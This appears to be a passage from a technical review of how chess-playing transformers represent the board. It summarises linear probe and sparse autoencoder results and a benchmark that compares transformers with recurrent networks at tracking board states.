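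*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer Othello model. This result is only partly comparable to chess, because Othello discs never move and the model has no paths to trace. In UCI chess, a one-layer model would have to identify every piece without following more than one link in its chain of moves.

A little evidence from chess fits the addition method. Davis and colleagues found that different move sequences leading to the same position produce activations that grow more similar in later layers. Adding up changes would have this effect, because the squares where a piece stopped along the way cancel out, whatever its route. But any other method that ends with a record of the current board would have the same effect.

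### Searching for board features without labels

Linear probes find only what the researcher asks for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal intermediate results that nobody thought to look for. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a long list of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The vector b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises large values of f, which pushes most of them to zero. Any one activation then comes from a few features, and researchers hope each has a meaning a person can recognise.

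Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on the 512-number activations after layer 6 of Karvonen's 8-layer chess model. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 features. Many features only marked the presence of certain characters, but others matched facts about the position. One responded when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook was attacking a queen anywhere on the board.

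The researchers devised two measures to score the features. Coverage tests whether one feature represents one fact. For every combination of piece and square, they find the feature that best detects it and calculate that feature's F1 score, the combination of precision and recall used earlier for probes. Coverage is the average of these scores. Board reconstruction tests whether the features together reveal the position. The researchers use 1,000 games to find features that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a particular piece on a particular square. They then predict a piece wherever at least one such feature is active in another 1,000 games, and compare the resulting board with the real one.

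| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These are each method's best scores. On the same task, the paper's breakdown by property gives lower best scores for the autoencoders, 0.41 and 0.67, without explaining the difference.

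Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features represent combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose such a feature is active only when there is a white knight on f3, but in just 30% of those positions. Its F1 score for the knight is 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.46. If two other such features are each active in a separate 30% of those positions, the three together identify the knight in 90% of them and score 0.95. Coverage counts only the best single feature, so it stays at 0.46.

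The network may store familiar groups of pieces as units, or the penalty on f may favour such features because one active feature is penalised less than two. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but they suggest why the autoencoder probes of Davis and colleagues could read most of the board but hardly edit it, because a feature for a pawn and a knight together is poorly suited to removing only the pawn.

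For other properties, the untrained network is an important comparison:

| Property | Linear probe | Autoencoder coverage, trained network | Autoencoder coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
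| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An F1 score of 0.52 may be very little evidence that a feature detects a property. If the property holds in 35% of positions, a feature that is always active gets the same score, because its precision is 0.35 and its recall is 1. So there is little sign that the autoencoders found a feature for giving check or for ambiguous moves.

The unsupervised search's most interesting success is a single direction that tracks well whether an en passant capture is available, which PGN doesn't mark. The network apparently computes this and stores it separately. It would need the information to predict the capture and to remove the right pawn afterwards.

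Karvonen and colleagues also show roughly when the network finds the pieces that have moved. An autoencoder trained on activations after layer 1 reconstructs the board with a score of only 0.01, compared with 0.85 at layer 6. Both scores exclude pieces on their starting squares, and including them would raise the layer-1 score to 0.52. The moved pieces therefore become readable somewhere between layers 1 and 6, as expected if finding them takes several steps. The autoencoders show what the network represents at each of these layers, but not how it computes one representation from the other. Researchers would have to connect the features of successive layers and test the connections by changing them to find that out.

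### Training on the board itself

A different approach is to train a network to compute the correct board and measure how well it learns. *Chess-World-Model*, by Walker and Lyons, does this with 10 million human games from Lichess. Each UCI move is one token, and a state counts as correct only if the network gets all 75 of its labels right.

The benchmark compares a transformer with three recurrent networks called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. In these recurrent designs, each move updates the memory in roughly this way:

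new memory = A × old memory + new information

The matrix A depends on the latest move. If A is diagonal, the update can only rescale each number in the memory separately. A non-diagonal matrix can also move information between those numbers. For example, multiplying the pair (a, b) by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives (b, a), so one update can swap two entries. Merrill and colleagues proved that designs restricted to diagonal matrices have the same limit as transformers, while those with unrestricted matrices can track five shuffled objects with one layer.

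The table gives the percentage of states that each network got completely right. The networks come in four sizes, with about 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters. Human games in the test average 69 moves, and the full random games average 328. A separate test uses random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

| Test games | Layers | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
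| Human | 1 | 26.7 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| Human | 2 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Human | 4 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| Human | 6 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| Random, human length | 1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| Random, human length | 2 | 39.1 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| Random, human length | 4 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Random, human length | 6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
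| Random, full length | 1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Random, full length | 2 | 8.6 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Random, full length | 4 | 59.5 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 56.9 |
| Random, full length | 6 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 61.2 |

On human games, four layers are enough for a transformer to get almost every state right. Accuracy rises steeply from one layer to four, as expected if tracing pieces takes several rounds of attention. With the doubling method, four layers could trace a piece that has moved nine times, which would cover most pieces in a 69-move game. But the larger networks also have longer activation vectors, from 128 numbers up to 512, so the improvement may not come from depth.

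About 17% of the human test states follow a sequence of moves that also occurs in the training data. The largest transformer still gets 99.95% of the others right, so memorised positions don't explain the result. Random games are harder for every network. They contain the same 1,968 move tokens as the training games, so the difficulty must come from unfamiliar combinations of moves. Length adds to the difficulty in the full-length random games, since few human games last nearly as long.

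The recurrent networks do much better than the transformer at the two smaller sizes, in line with the theory. Their advantage is inconsistent at six layers, where the transformer beats SLiCE on the shortened random games. A single recurrent layer gets at most 52% of states from human games right, so a small network that can in principle track five shuffled objects won't necessarily learn to track a chessboard.

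Walker and Lyons also trained versions of the recurrent networks with more restricted updates. On the shortened random games, SLiCE scored 5 to 22 points higher than its diagonal version, and Mamba-3 scored 3 to 13 points higher than its predecessor, Mamba-2. The restricted versions in these comparisons have fewer parameters, but that can't fully explain SLiCE's advantage, because SLiCE with 18.6 million parameters scored 94.4%, while a diagonal version with 27.2 million scored 91.3%.

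The full-length scores count a state as wrong if one move counter is wrong, even if every square is right. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score at six layers, but it gets all 64 squares right in 87.4% of states, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. The transformer gets the full board right least often of the four models.

Counters probably also contribute to the collapse in very long games. The transformer's score on random games falls from almost 100% in the first 20 moves to 80% around move 170, and to 0.04% after move 400. Each move number is a separate label, and few human games reach a move number of 200, so the network has had hardly any training on the labels for higher numbers. After move 400, it still gets 96% of the individual labels right, or 72 of 75. All three recurrent networks also score zero after 500 moves, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to transformers.

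The board-trained network is given the correct board during training, with about 51 billion labels in one pass through the games. A next-move model predicts only one move in each position, and that move may depend on only a few squares. Its training doesn't directly penalise an error about, for example, a rook in the far corner. The board-trained network never chooses a move, so its accuracy can't show whether a move-predicting network would use such a board.

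The benchmark makes lack of depth an unlikely reason for the probe errors in Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model. The last-layer probe misreads about two squares per position in that 12-layer model, yet a six-layer transformer can work out nearly every human position from UCI moves without an error. Tracking the misread squares may improve next-move prediction too little for the 12-layer model to learn it, or the model may track them in a form or at a layer that the probe can't read.
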